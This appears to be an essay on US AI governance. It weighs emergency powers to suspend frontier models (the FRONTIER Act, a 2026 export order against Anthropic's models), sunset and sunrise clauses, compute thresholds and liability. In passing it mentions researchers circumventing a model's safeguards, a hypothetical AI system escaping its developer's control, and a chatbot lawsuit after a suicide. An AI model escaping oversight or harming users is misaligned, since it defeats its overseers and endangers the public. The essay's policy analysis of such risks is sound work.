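The National Transportation Safety Board investigates aviation accidents, publishes its findings and recommends changes. In 2021 President Biden ordered the creation of a similar body for serious computer attacks, the Cyber Safety Review Board, which began work in February 2022. Its members came from government and technology companies. It had no power to compel witnesses or documents.

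Even so, the board produced useful work. In 2024 it reported that a series of avoidable mistakes by Microsoft had led to a Chinese intrusion into the company's email service. Microsoft soon afterwards tied part of its executives' pay to security. The board was investigating Chinese break-ins at American telephone companies when the Department of Homeland Security dismissed its members in January 2025. The department needed only a memorandum to do this, whereas abolishing the National Transportation Safety Board would take an act of Congress.

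The government could create a similar board for AI by order within months, but a company under investigation would know that the board might not outlast the president. Some incidents take more than a year to investigate properly.

### Whether fast measures last

These examples might suggest that whatever officials adopt quickly, their successors undo quickly. The FAA's rule for Hawaiian air tours is a counterexample.

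| Measure | How officials adopted it | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|
| Hawaiian air tour rule, 1994 | Emergency rule without prior comment | Renewed several times, permanent since 2007 |
| Cyber Safety Review Board, 2022 | Executive order | Ended by memorandum after three years |
| Order on AI, 2023 | Executive order | Revoked after nearly 15 months |
| Chip export rule, 2025 | Interim final rule, exempt from notice and comment | Abandoned after four months |

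The FAA wrote its rule to expire after three years but kept renewing it under presidents of both parties. The rule addressed a danger that could be measured in crashes, and few voters had strong feelings about helicopter altitudes. All three measures that ended early did so under a new president who disliked his predecessor's policies. Slow measures face the same risk. In 2025 Congress and President Trump cancelled an EPA air pollution rule that had gone through the full procedure.

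How a measure ends depends more on its legal form than on how long it took to make. A new president can revoke an executive order in an afternoon. An interim final rule issued for good cause is harder to remove, because the next administration must either complete a new rulemaking or show good cause of its own. If a reporting duty should outlast an election, an agency that can issue an interim rule should therefore do so rather than wait for a presidential order. A short statute would be safer than either. Four cases are too few to show how often fast measures survive.

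### The order against Fable and Mythos

On June 12, 2026, ten days after Trump signed his order, the government stopped two models already on the market. According to PBS's *Anthropic disables new AI model after White House security directive*, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had warned the White House that researchers had found a way around the safeguards of Fable 5, Anthropic's new public model. The same day, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter under its export control powers. The company reportedly had 90 minutes to comply, according to the headline of Daily Sabah's *Trump admin reportedly gave Anthropic 90 minutes to pull AI models*.

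Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the letter required a licence for any export or domestic transfer of Fable 5 and the more powerful Mythos 5. Anthropic had to cut off all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States. The company said it could comply only by disabling both models for every customer, so Americans lost access too. The public blackout was temporary, and Anthropic released a successor, Fable 5.2, in November.

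It is hard to judge whether the order was justified. Sacks accused Anthropic of releasing the model recklessly, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported, while many former officials and security experts questioned the order. Anthropic replied that the flaw was narrow and that competitors' models had the same capability. People close to the matter quoted in The Irish Times' *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models* (2026) said that agencies in the same department had tested Fable 5 and approved its launch only days earlier. Those testers may have missed something, or the officials who stopped the model may have overreacted. An independent body could have asked both groups to explain themselves, but nobody had to do so before the models went offline.

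The order may also have damaged the voluntary system that Trump had just announced. An unnamed legal expert told Bloomberg Government (*Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers*) that developers might stop sharing models with the government if sharing did not protect them from sudden action.

Export law already lets the government halt some models quickly, with few limits on how officials use it. But it was designed to keep goods and knowledge from foreigners, so it is poorly suited to a domestic safety emergency. It does little to stop a model that runs only inside its American developer and is dangerous there. A power designed for safety emergencies could cover that case and also place tighter limits on officials.

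### The power in the FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act, as introduced in July, would let the secretary of commerce suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The text published by Representative Trahan's office divides the process into two stages.

1. **Provisional order.** The secretary can act on a preliminary view of the danger. The developer first gets notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the secretary decides in writing that there is no time. The order lasts up to 45 days. The developer has 10 days to ask for a hearing, and the secretary then has 30 days to hold it and decide.
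2. **Final order.** The secretary must set out the facts and reasons in writing. The order lasts 90 days, and each renewal needs a new finding based on current facts. The developer can challenge it in the federal district court in Washington.

The secretary must lift an order once the danger has passed. A company that disobeys could pay up to $10 million a day, and people who wilfully disobey could go to prison for up to ten years. The order would normally also cover modified versions of the model and new models trained largely on its outputs, so a developer could not evade it by renaming a slightly altered copy.

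The bill is designed much more carefully than the June letter, but its protection against abuse is weaker than it looks. The government has to prove its case, but only at a hearing run by the secretary or an official the secretary picks. In court, the developer has to show that the order is arbitrary or unlawful. No court could review a provisional order before a final one exists, except on a claim that the act itself is unconstitutional. A secretary could therefore stop a model for 45 days, let the order lapse, and never have to defend it before a judge. The bill would forbid a second provisional order on the same facts, but 45 days is a long time in a market where leading models change every few months.

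The definition of the danger is also broad. It treats a catastrophic risk as imminent if the risk is "present or impending", even if the harm itself is not. An official could therefore argue that any model able to help with a major cyberattack already meets the test. Congress could narrow the definition by requiring evidence that the harm is likely to happen soon, or that the developer could not reverse it later.

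The bill would make this process the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. That limit would be valuable, but officials could argue that it did not apply if they instead cited foreign access or general national security, as they did in June.

### Asking a judge first

The kill-switch bill from Representatives Lieu and Moran would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown in certain emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). The FRONTIER Act does not clearly require companies to build a kill switch. Under Anthropic's draft, the government would have to prove an imminent catastrophic risk to a court before it could block a model.

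American safety law already lets some officials stop work on their own and requires others to go through a court. A federal mine inspector who finds an imminent danger can order miners out on the spot. An OSHA inspector who finds one in a factory has to ask the Labor Department to seek a court order. Requiring a judge's approval forces officials to write down their evidence before they act. It also makes it much harder for a president to punish a company for its politics, as a district court found the government had done when it designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk.

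When officials need court approval, a federal judge can issue a temporary restraining order within hours, without hearing the other side if necessary. The order usually lasts up to 14 days. The standard of proof is a greater difficulty than speed. In the first hours after an AI system escapes its developer's control, officials may know only that something is badly wrong. If the law requires them to prove that a catastrophe is imminent, they may have to wait until it is too late to prevent it.

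A better rule would let officials act first and require a judge's approval soon afterwards. Under surveillance law, for example, the attorney general can authorise emergency wiretapping of a suspected foreign agent but must apply to a special court within seven days. An AI order could similarly lapse after seven days unless a judge found reasonable grounds for it. To keep it in force beyond a few weeks, the government would have to produce stronger evidence.

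| Design | Abuse | Error | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act as introduced | Up to 45 days without ordinary court review | Commerce reviews its own decision | Hours |
| Judge approves first | Hardest to abuse | May block a justified stop when evidence is thin | Hours to days, longer if the judge wants more proof |
| Officials act, judge approves within a week | About a week without review | A judge can correct it early | Hours |

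The length of the first order matters because officials with weak evidence can justify a short stop much more easily than a long one. Suppose a model earns $20 billion a year and a disaster would cost $40 billion. Stopping the model for a week would cost about $400 million, which is worthwhile if the stop has at least a 1 percent chance of preventing the disaster. Stopping it for 45 days would cost about $2.5 billion, so the chance would have to be at least about 6 percent. These figures leave out the losses of customers who depend on the model, which could be larger than the developer's.

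Inaction by officials is harder to legislate against. After a Boeing 737 MAX crashed in October 2018, the FAA estimated that the model might have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if nobody fixed it. The agency had the power to ground the model at once but let it keep flying while Boeing worked on a repair. A second crash killed 157 people in March 2019.

The FRONTIER Act would partly address this problem by requiring auditors of the largest developers to notify the secretary within 72 hours if they find an imminent catastrophic risk. But the secretary would not have to respond, and smaller frontier developers would have no such auditor. Congress could require the secretary to answer each warning in writing within a few days and send a copy to the relevant committees. Officials could still decide not to act, but they would have to give their reasons early enough for others to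 object.

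## Rules designed to be revised

Emergency measures save time by skipping checks. Legislators can also act earlier while keeping the checks, if they accept weaker evidence and arrange for someone to correct the law later. In The Regulatory Review's *How to Regulate, or Not Regulate, AI*, Viktor Mayer-Schönberger and Urs Gasser defend this approach with the example of early steam trains. Authorities worried that passengers would run out of oxygen at more than 20 miles an hour, and neglected the much greater danger of exploding boilers. Lawmakers may also focus on the wrong danger in AI, so Mayer-Schönberger and Gasser want them to expect to change the rules. They admit that this is hard, because agreeing on a rule takes so much effort that institutions tend to leave it alone afterwards.

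### Sunset clauses

An ordinary law stays in force until someone repeals it, but a law with a sunset clause expires on a set date unless both chambers pass a renewal and the president signs it. *Temporary Legislation* (Gersen, 2007) recounts that the device is older than Congress. Alexander Hamilton defended the Constitution's two-year limit on army funding because it would force legislators to debate and vote on the army in public, giving opponents a chance to warn the country. In the First Congress, Elbridge Gerry argued for an end date on a law taxing imports because otherwise the president or a single chamber could block its repeal.

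Gersen thinks temporary laws suit newly recognised risks especially well, because legislators can act while they know little and decide again when they know more. The case for acting early is also stronger when a law is easy to end, since a mistaken law then does less lasting damage.

But Gerry's argument also works in reverse. The president or a single chamber can block the repeal of a permanent law, but either can also end a temporary law by blocking its renewal. Suppose each renewal has an 80 percent chance of passing. A law that expires every two years needs four renewals to last a decade, so its chance of lasting that long is 0.8⁴, or about 41 percent. A law that expires after five years needs only one renewal, so its chance is 80 percent.

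Congress has sometimes used an expiry date to reconsider a law seriously. It intensely debated the temporary parts of the USA PATRIOT Act, the antiterrorism law of 2001, before renewing most of them in March 2006. It let the 1994 ban on certain assault weapons lapse after ten years. Useful laws can also lapse through neglect. A 2015 law that protects companies when they share information about cyberattacks expired on September 30, 2025, despite broad support, and Congress revived it six weeks later for less than three months. The June 2026 draft that preceded the FRONTIER Act would have extended the 2015 law through fiscal 2035, according to GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026), but the sponsors left the extension out of the July bill.

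Renewals also attract lobbying. Gersen notes that temporary laws affect how easily interest groups can seek favours and how easily legislators can extract something in return. Congress created a tax credit for corporate research in 1981 and renewed it more than a dozen times before making it permanent in 2015. Each expiry gave companies a reason to lobby and legislators a reason to ask them for donations. With a temporary AI safety duty, companies would lobby against renewal, and the duty would lapse if they succeeded even once.

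Congress can shift this advantage by choosing which provisions expire. The June draft limited its ban on state laws to three years, as the Future of Privacy Forum explains. If the federal duties outlasted the ban, developers that wanted a single national rulebook would have to ask Congress to renew it, and safety groups could demand stronger duties in exchange. An expiry date on the duties themselves would give developers that bargaining power.

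### Delayed starts

Dickinson and Frazier also recommend sunrise clauses, which postpone a duty until certain conditions are met. For example, developers might not have to submit safety assessments until an agency employs people who can judge them. This keeps companies from producing assessments that the agency can't evaluate, and it gives Congress a reason to pay for the staff.

The weakness of a sunrise clause is that whoever controls its condition can keep the law from taking effect. An administration opposed to AI regulation could refuse to hire the experts, and the duty would never begin. The FRONTIER Act runs this risk because it provides no money for the office it creates. A sunrise clause therefore needs a latest start date, like the fixed dates the European Union chose when it postponed its rules for high-risk AI systems.

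The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) uses fixed deadlines instead of conditions. Large developers would have to publish a safety framework and hire an auditor within a year of the act's passage, or within 90 days of first qualifying as large if that is later. A year is generous for the framework, since most of them already publish one under California law. The delay makes more sense for the audit, because qualified auditors are scarce. A duty to report incidents needs hardly any delay, because an office can collect reports before it can analyse them well.

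### Required reviews, and how often agencies revise rules

Congress can also order an agency to check whether a rule has worked. Presidents since Jimmy Carter have told agencies to re-examine their old rules, and since 1980 the Regulatory Flexibility Act has required agencies to review, every ten years, rules that significantly affect many small businesses. These requirements are based on the assumption that agencies would not otherwise revisit their rules.

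In *Dynamic Rulemaking* (2016), Wagner, West and colleagues traced 183 rules from the EPA, OSHA and the Federal Communications Commission. The agencies had revised 73 percent of the rules at least once, making 462 revisions in all. Formal reviews prompted fewer than 1 percent of the revisions. Agencies made most of them in response to their own experience, such as a series of accidents on construction sites, or to requests from affected companies and groups.

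So agencies change rules far more often than the ossification thesis might suggest, though some of the changes were trivial, such as OSHA replacing "of" with "or" in a table. The share of rules changed also varied by agency, from nearly 90 percent at the EPA to little more than half at OSHA. The sample starts in the mid-1970s, so it leaves out most of OSHA's limits on workers' exposure to chemicals, which date from 1971 and are one of the best-known examples of neglect.

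Only a third of the revisions went through notice and comment. Skipping it made the others quicker, but few outsiders could object to them. The closest parallel to AI testing is a set of EPA rules that required manufacturers to test particular chemicals. The EPA revised every one of these rules, nearly always at the request of regulated companies, often made by letter or fax. The public usually learned of a change after the company and the agency had agreed on it, and often after the company had finished the test. The EPA changed one of the rules five times in six years without taking comments, and although each change looked minor, together they were significant.

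An AI agency would face the same pressure. Developers will find real faults in a testing rule, and the agency should be able to fix them in weeks. It could post each request for a change on the day it arrives and give everyone else two weeks to reply. That would preserve much of the value of a comment period with little delay.

Formal reviews could still help if they had consequences. Dickinson and Frazier want the law to specify who carries out the review, what they measure and which findings lead to revision or repeal, because otherwise the review can become a formality. The FRONTIER Act would require a yearly review of the minimum contents of safety frameworks, but it would let the under secretary who wrote them decide whether to update them. The bill would also have GAO report every year on whether auditors are independent of the AI industry. Congress could extend that report to cover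 whether the duties are reducing any risk, so that people who did not write the rules would do part of the review.

### Conditions that tighten a rule

Most reviews look for rules to loosen. Wansley (2015), in *Cost-Benefit Analysis as a Commitment Device*, proposed a procedure for making them stricter:

1. The agency issues the strictest rule it can justify today. It also describes a stricter one that it expects to justify later, and the evidence that would justify it.
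2. Anyone outside the government may produce that evidence, for example by inventing a cheaper way to comply.
3. If the evidence is credible, the agency must redo its analysis, with the stricter rule as its proposal.
4. The agency adopts the stricter rule unless the new analysis counts against it. It then describes the next step.

Wansley's main example was lead. The president of a large lead company admitted in 1921 that lead was a poison, but the first meaningful federal restriction on lead paint came only in 1971. Under Wansley's procedure, inventors would have known that developing a successful substitute would create a market for it. A company with a good substitute would also have had a reason to support the stricter rule while its competitors opposed it.

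The idea could suit the protection of model weights. Suppose an agency requires protection against ordinary criminals now and names protection against foreign intelligence services as the next step, which would cost $100 million a year. In the earlier illustration of a disaster that kills a million people, a rule at that price breaks even if it cuts the yearly risk by 1 in 130,000. If a start-up brings the cost down to $10 million, a cut of 1 in 1.3 million is enough. The true probability is as uncertain as before, but for any given cut in risk, the stricter rule's benefits are now ten times larger relative to its cost.

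This procedure keeps the economic analysis and the chance to comment, and it saves time because the agency has drafted the next rule in advance. Its main weakness is that the evidence may come from a company that wants to sell the remedy. The company may exaggerate how well its product works, or press for a rule that only its product satisfies. A later administration could also withdraw the commitment through a new rulemaking. Wansley argues mainly from reasoning and history, so it is hard to say how often agencies would keep such commitments.

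Holden Karnofsky described a related approach in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), written for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank. In an if-then commitment, a developer promises that if a model proves to have a certain dangerous ability, the developer will put certain protections in place before using it, delaying it if necessary. One of his examples is a model that could guide a novice through making a chemical or biological weapon. People who disagree about whether such a model will ever exist can still agree on what to do if it does, and developers have to do little until then.

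Several developers have made commitments of this kind. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections because it could not rule out that the model had crossed its threshold for help with weapons. But a company can weaken its own commitments. In April 2025 OpenAI wrote that it might adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. A law could stop developers from lowering their standards to match one another.

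If a legal version imposed new duties when a developer found a dangerous ability, developers would have a reason not to look for one, as *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) points out. The duty to test should therefore apply regardless of what the developer expects to find, and a developer that skips a test should face the same duties as one whose model failed it. Someone independent should also choose the tests, because a developer could prefer easy ones. Under the FRONTIER Act, developers would choose the risk thresholds in their own frameworks, subject to the under secretary's minimum requirements, so those requirements would determine whether the commitments constrain developers.

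### Why computing thresholds age

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the FRONTIER Act all use a threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations to define a frontier model. According to Ball and Ramakrishnan, SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed, used that threshold as a rough way to cover the generation of models after GPT-4. Nothing in the research suggested that models become dangerous at that point.

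The threshold began to go out of date almost at once. In September 2024 OpenAI introduced o1, a model that reasons before it answers and does better the longer it reasons. Much of its ability came from computation done while answering, which a training threshold does not count. A smaller version, o1-mini, was almost certainly below 10<sup>26</sup> operations but beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics. Dozens of small models working together could also be more dangerous than one large model that the law covers.

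Training has become more efficient too. In 2024 researchers at Epoch AI estimated that the computing power needed for a given level of language-model performance had halved about every eight months. At that rate, it would halve three times in two years. A developer could then match a model trained with 10<sup>26</sup> operations by using 1.25 × 10<sup>25</sup>, and the law would not cover the new model.

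Meanwhile, cheaper computing brings ordinary models over the threshold, as Dickinson and Frazier warned. A fixed threshold therefore misses some dangerous models and covers a growing number of ordinary ones. Raising it would miss more dangerous models, and lowering it would cover more ordinary ones.

Companies and regulators may also disagree about which computing power to count. The FRONTIER Act includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. But its definition does not settle whether to include failed training runs or the computing power used to generate training data with another model. A developer close to the threshold would have a strong incentive to leave both out to stay below it.

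### Updating the number

The simplest remedy is to let an agency change the threshold, as the European Commission can by delegated act. The FRONTIER Act would require a review at least every two years. The under secretary would have to go through notice and comment, and a new threshold could not take effect until 180 days after publication.

But the under secretary could only raise the number. Under the bill, the threshold should cover models that present catastrophic risk, and the under secretary should consider advances in efficiency. Those advances are a reason to lower the number. If a dangerous model needed only 1.25 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations two years from now, the under secretary would have to ask Congress for a new law. The same restriction applies to the bill's thresholds for revenue and spending.

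Allowing the agency only to raise the threshold is reasonable in one respect, because it assures small developers that no official will extend expensive duties to them without a vote in Congress. But it also means that pressure from industry can only move the threshold up. If an official raised it too far, opponents could argue in court that this violated the bill's own criteria, but members of the public might struggle to show the injury needed for standing. A better clause would let the agency move the number either way within a range, perhaps from 10<sup>25</sup> to 10<sup>27</sup>. The 180-day delay would also make more sense then, because companies need time to prepare for new duties but very little time to stop performing old ones.

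California's legislature gave up even more flexibility. An early version of SB 53 let the attorney general adjust the definition of a covered developer. According to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025), legislators removed this power "to address opposition concerns" and raised the revenue threshold for large developers from $100 million to $500 million. The state's Department of Technology will instead recommend updates every year, starting by January 1, 2027, but only the legislature can adopt them, as Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains. This keeps elected politicians in charge, but every update must pass through all the veto points again.

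### Regulating the company

Ball and Ramakrishnan would base a rule's coverage on the company instead of the model. As an illustration, they suggested covering any developer that spends more than $1 billion a year on research and development of general-purpose AI. Ramakrishnan is a law professor, and Ball joined the Trump administration's science office after they wrote the paper.

They compared AI developers with banks. A drug stays the same after it leaves the factory, so regulators can approve it as a product. A bank's safety depends on how the whole company behaves from day to day, and so does a frontier AI developer's. A developer might fail to screen an employee who then sabotages its systems, or let a foreign government steal a secret training method. A rule about individual models would not address either failure.

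A spending threshold should also go out of date more slowly, because the list of companies at the frontier changes less than their models do. Legislators can understand it without knowing how training works. It also exempts start-ups, which reduces the risk that large companies will use the law against smaller rivals.

A company could try to split its spending among several subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan answer that courts and regulators already know how to treat related companies as one, and that evasion would be obvious among so few companies. But if dangerous abilities become cheap, a company well below the threshold could build a model that helps someone make a biological weapon. Ball and Ramakrishnan admit they don't have a very good answer to this, although they think the largest developers would still need rules of their own.

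Regulating only the five to ten American companies at the frontier also risks regulatory capture. The agency's staff would deal with the same few firms for years and might hope to work for them later. Those firms could lobby over the spending threshold or what counts as research.

| Basis for coverage | How it fails over time | How opponents could weaken it |
|---|---|---|
| Computing number fixed in a statute | Misses efficient models, covers ordinary ones | Block every amendment |
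| Computing number that an agency can update | Still ignores computing power spent during use | Press officials to raise it |
| Company spending | Misses dangerous models from small developers | Lobby over the amount or the definition of spending |

Lawmakers have partly moved towards regulating companies. New York's 2026 amendment to the RAISE Act replaced the computing threshold for large developers with a revenue threshold of $500 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. The amendment also cut the maximum penalty for repeat violations from $30 million to $3 million. Reopening a law to improve one definition also lets opponents weaken other parts of it.

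The FRONTIER Act combines both approaches, but a company has to meet every test before the heavier duties apply. A developer that spent $5 billion on AI without training a model above 10<sup>26</sup> operations would escape them. If Congress let a company qualify through either its models or its spending, each test would cover some of the gaps in the other. More ordinary companies would then qualify too, so the duties attached to the weaker test should be light.

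### Leaving it to the courts

Dickinson and Frazier prefer the common law to new statutes. It is the oldest system of rules designed to be revised, since judges adapt it with each new case. When proof of carelessness is missing, courts can still hold a manufacturer liable for a defect, or they can infer carelessness from an accident that would not normally happen without it.

Dickinson and Frazier also value the courts' political independence. People sue to recover their own losses, whatever the president thinks of AI regulation. This is an advantage now that the president controls nearly every federal agency.

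A court cannot collect more than a company is worth, and the economist Steven Shavell showed in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986) that this weakens the company's incentive to take care. Suppose a developer worth $20 billion runs a 1 in 1,000 risk of causing $1 trillion in damage. The expected harm is $1 billion, but the developer can lose only the $20 billion it has, so its own expected loss is $20 million. A $100 million precaution that removed the risk would be well worth taking for society but not for the developer. Dickinson and Frazier mention insurance, but a company has little reason to insure against losses it would never have to pay. The government can make insurance compulsory, as it does for nuclear power plants, but that requires a statute.

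Another difficulty is that some harm is hard to trace. From the 1940s until 1971, American doctors gave pregnant women a drug called DES, which caused cancer in some of their daughters many years later. By then, many of the daughters could not find out which company had made the pills. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), California's highest court let them collect damages from the manufacturers in proportion to each company's market share, but courts in several other states refused to do the same. Someone harmed by a cyberattack may be in a worse position, because the attacker may have used an AI model whose weights anyone can download and left no record of which model it was.

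Settlements also limit what courts can learn. In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued the chatbot company Character.AI after the suicide of her 14-year-old son. A judge let most of the case proceed in May 2025, and the parties agreed to settle in January 2026. The family avoided a trial, but no court decided whether the chatbot was defective, so other companies learned little about what the law requires.

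These weaknesses justify supplementing the common law but not displacing it. Published safety frameworks and incident reports could help an injured person show what a developer knew. The FRONTIER Act would leave generally applicable state laws in place, so ordinary negligence claims against developers should remain available.

The bill would protect licensed auditors of the largest developers from lawsuits over catastrophic losses unless someone who was injured, or the family of someone who died, proves wilful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence. An auditor that followed its legal obligations and official guidance would have a complete defence. Without some protection, few firms might accept the work, because a single disaster could bankrupt them. But an auditor paid by the developer would then have less to fear from a careless assessment, and its main penalty would be the loss of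 its licence. A cap on damages would give auditors more incentive to be careful than this protection does.

### A worked example

Suppose Congress passes a short statute that requires frontier developers to test their models for catastrophic risks before release and report the results. An agency sets the coverage threshold and lists the tests after a 30-day comment period, and the rule expires after two years. A real bill from Senators Hawley and Blumenthal would similarly require developers above a computing threshold to submit models to the Energy Department for testing before release, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*.

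| Stage | Who could block or weaken the duty | A partial remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | A committee chair, 41 senators or the president; developers could ask for a threshold that can only rise | Let the threshold move both ways within a range |
| Drafting the rule | A president who opposes it; developers that withhold test results | Put a temporary threshold in the statute, so the duty applies without a rule |
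| White House review | OIRA, for up to 90 days each time | Allow 28 days, as for deregulation |
| Comment period | Developers, which have staff ready to comment when smaller groups do not | Publish the main options months earlier |
| Lawsuit | A judge who suspends the rule | Keep the duty to report in force during the case |
| Testing | A developer that chooses easy tests | Let the agency choose the tests and the testers |
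| Expiry | Officials who let the rule lapse by doing nothing | Return to the temporary threshold if the rule lapses |

The expiry date needs particular care. Suppose the agency takes three months to draft the rule, one month to receive comments and another to answer them. Two White House reviews would bring the total to about seven months if each takes 28 days, or about eleven if each takes 90. If the two years run from the day the president signs the statute, the rule will be in force for only about 17 months with the shorter reviews, or 13 with the longer ones.

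Renewing the rule would take as long as making it. With short reviews, the agency would have to start the renewal after ten months of test results, but with long reviews it would have to start after only two, when it would know hardly more than it did the first time. If the two years ran instead from the day the rule took effect, the agency would have 17 or 13 months of results before it had to start.

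Congress also has to decide what happens if nobody renews the rule. If the whole duty lapses, developers gain from every delay. If the statute's temporary threshold returns instead, and it is lower than the agency's, more models will need testing, so developers will have a reason to want the renewal finished on time.
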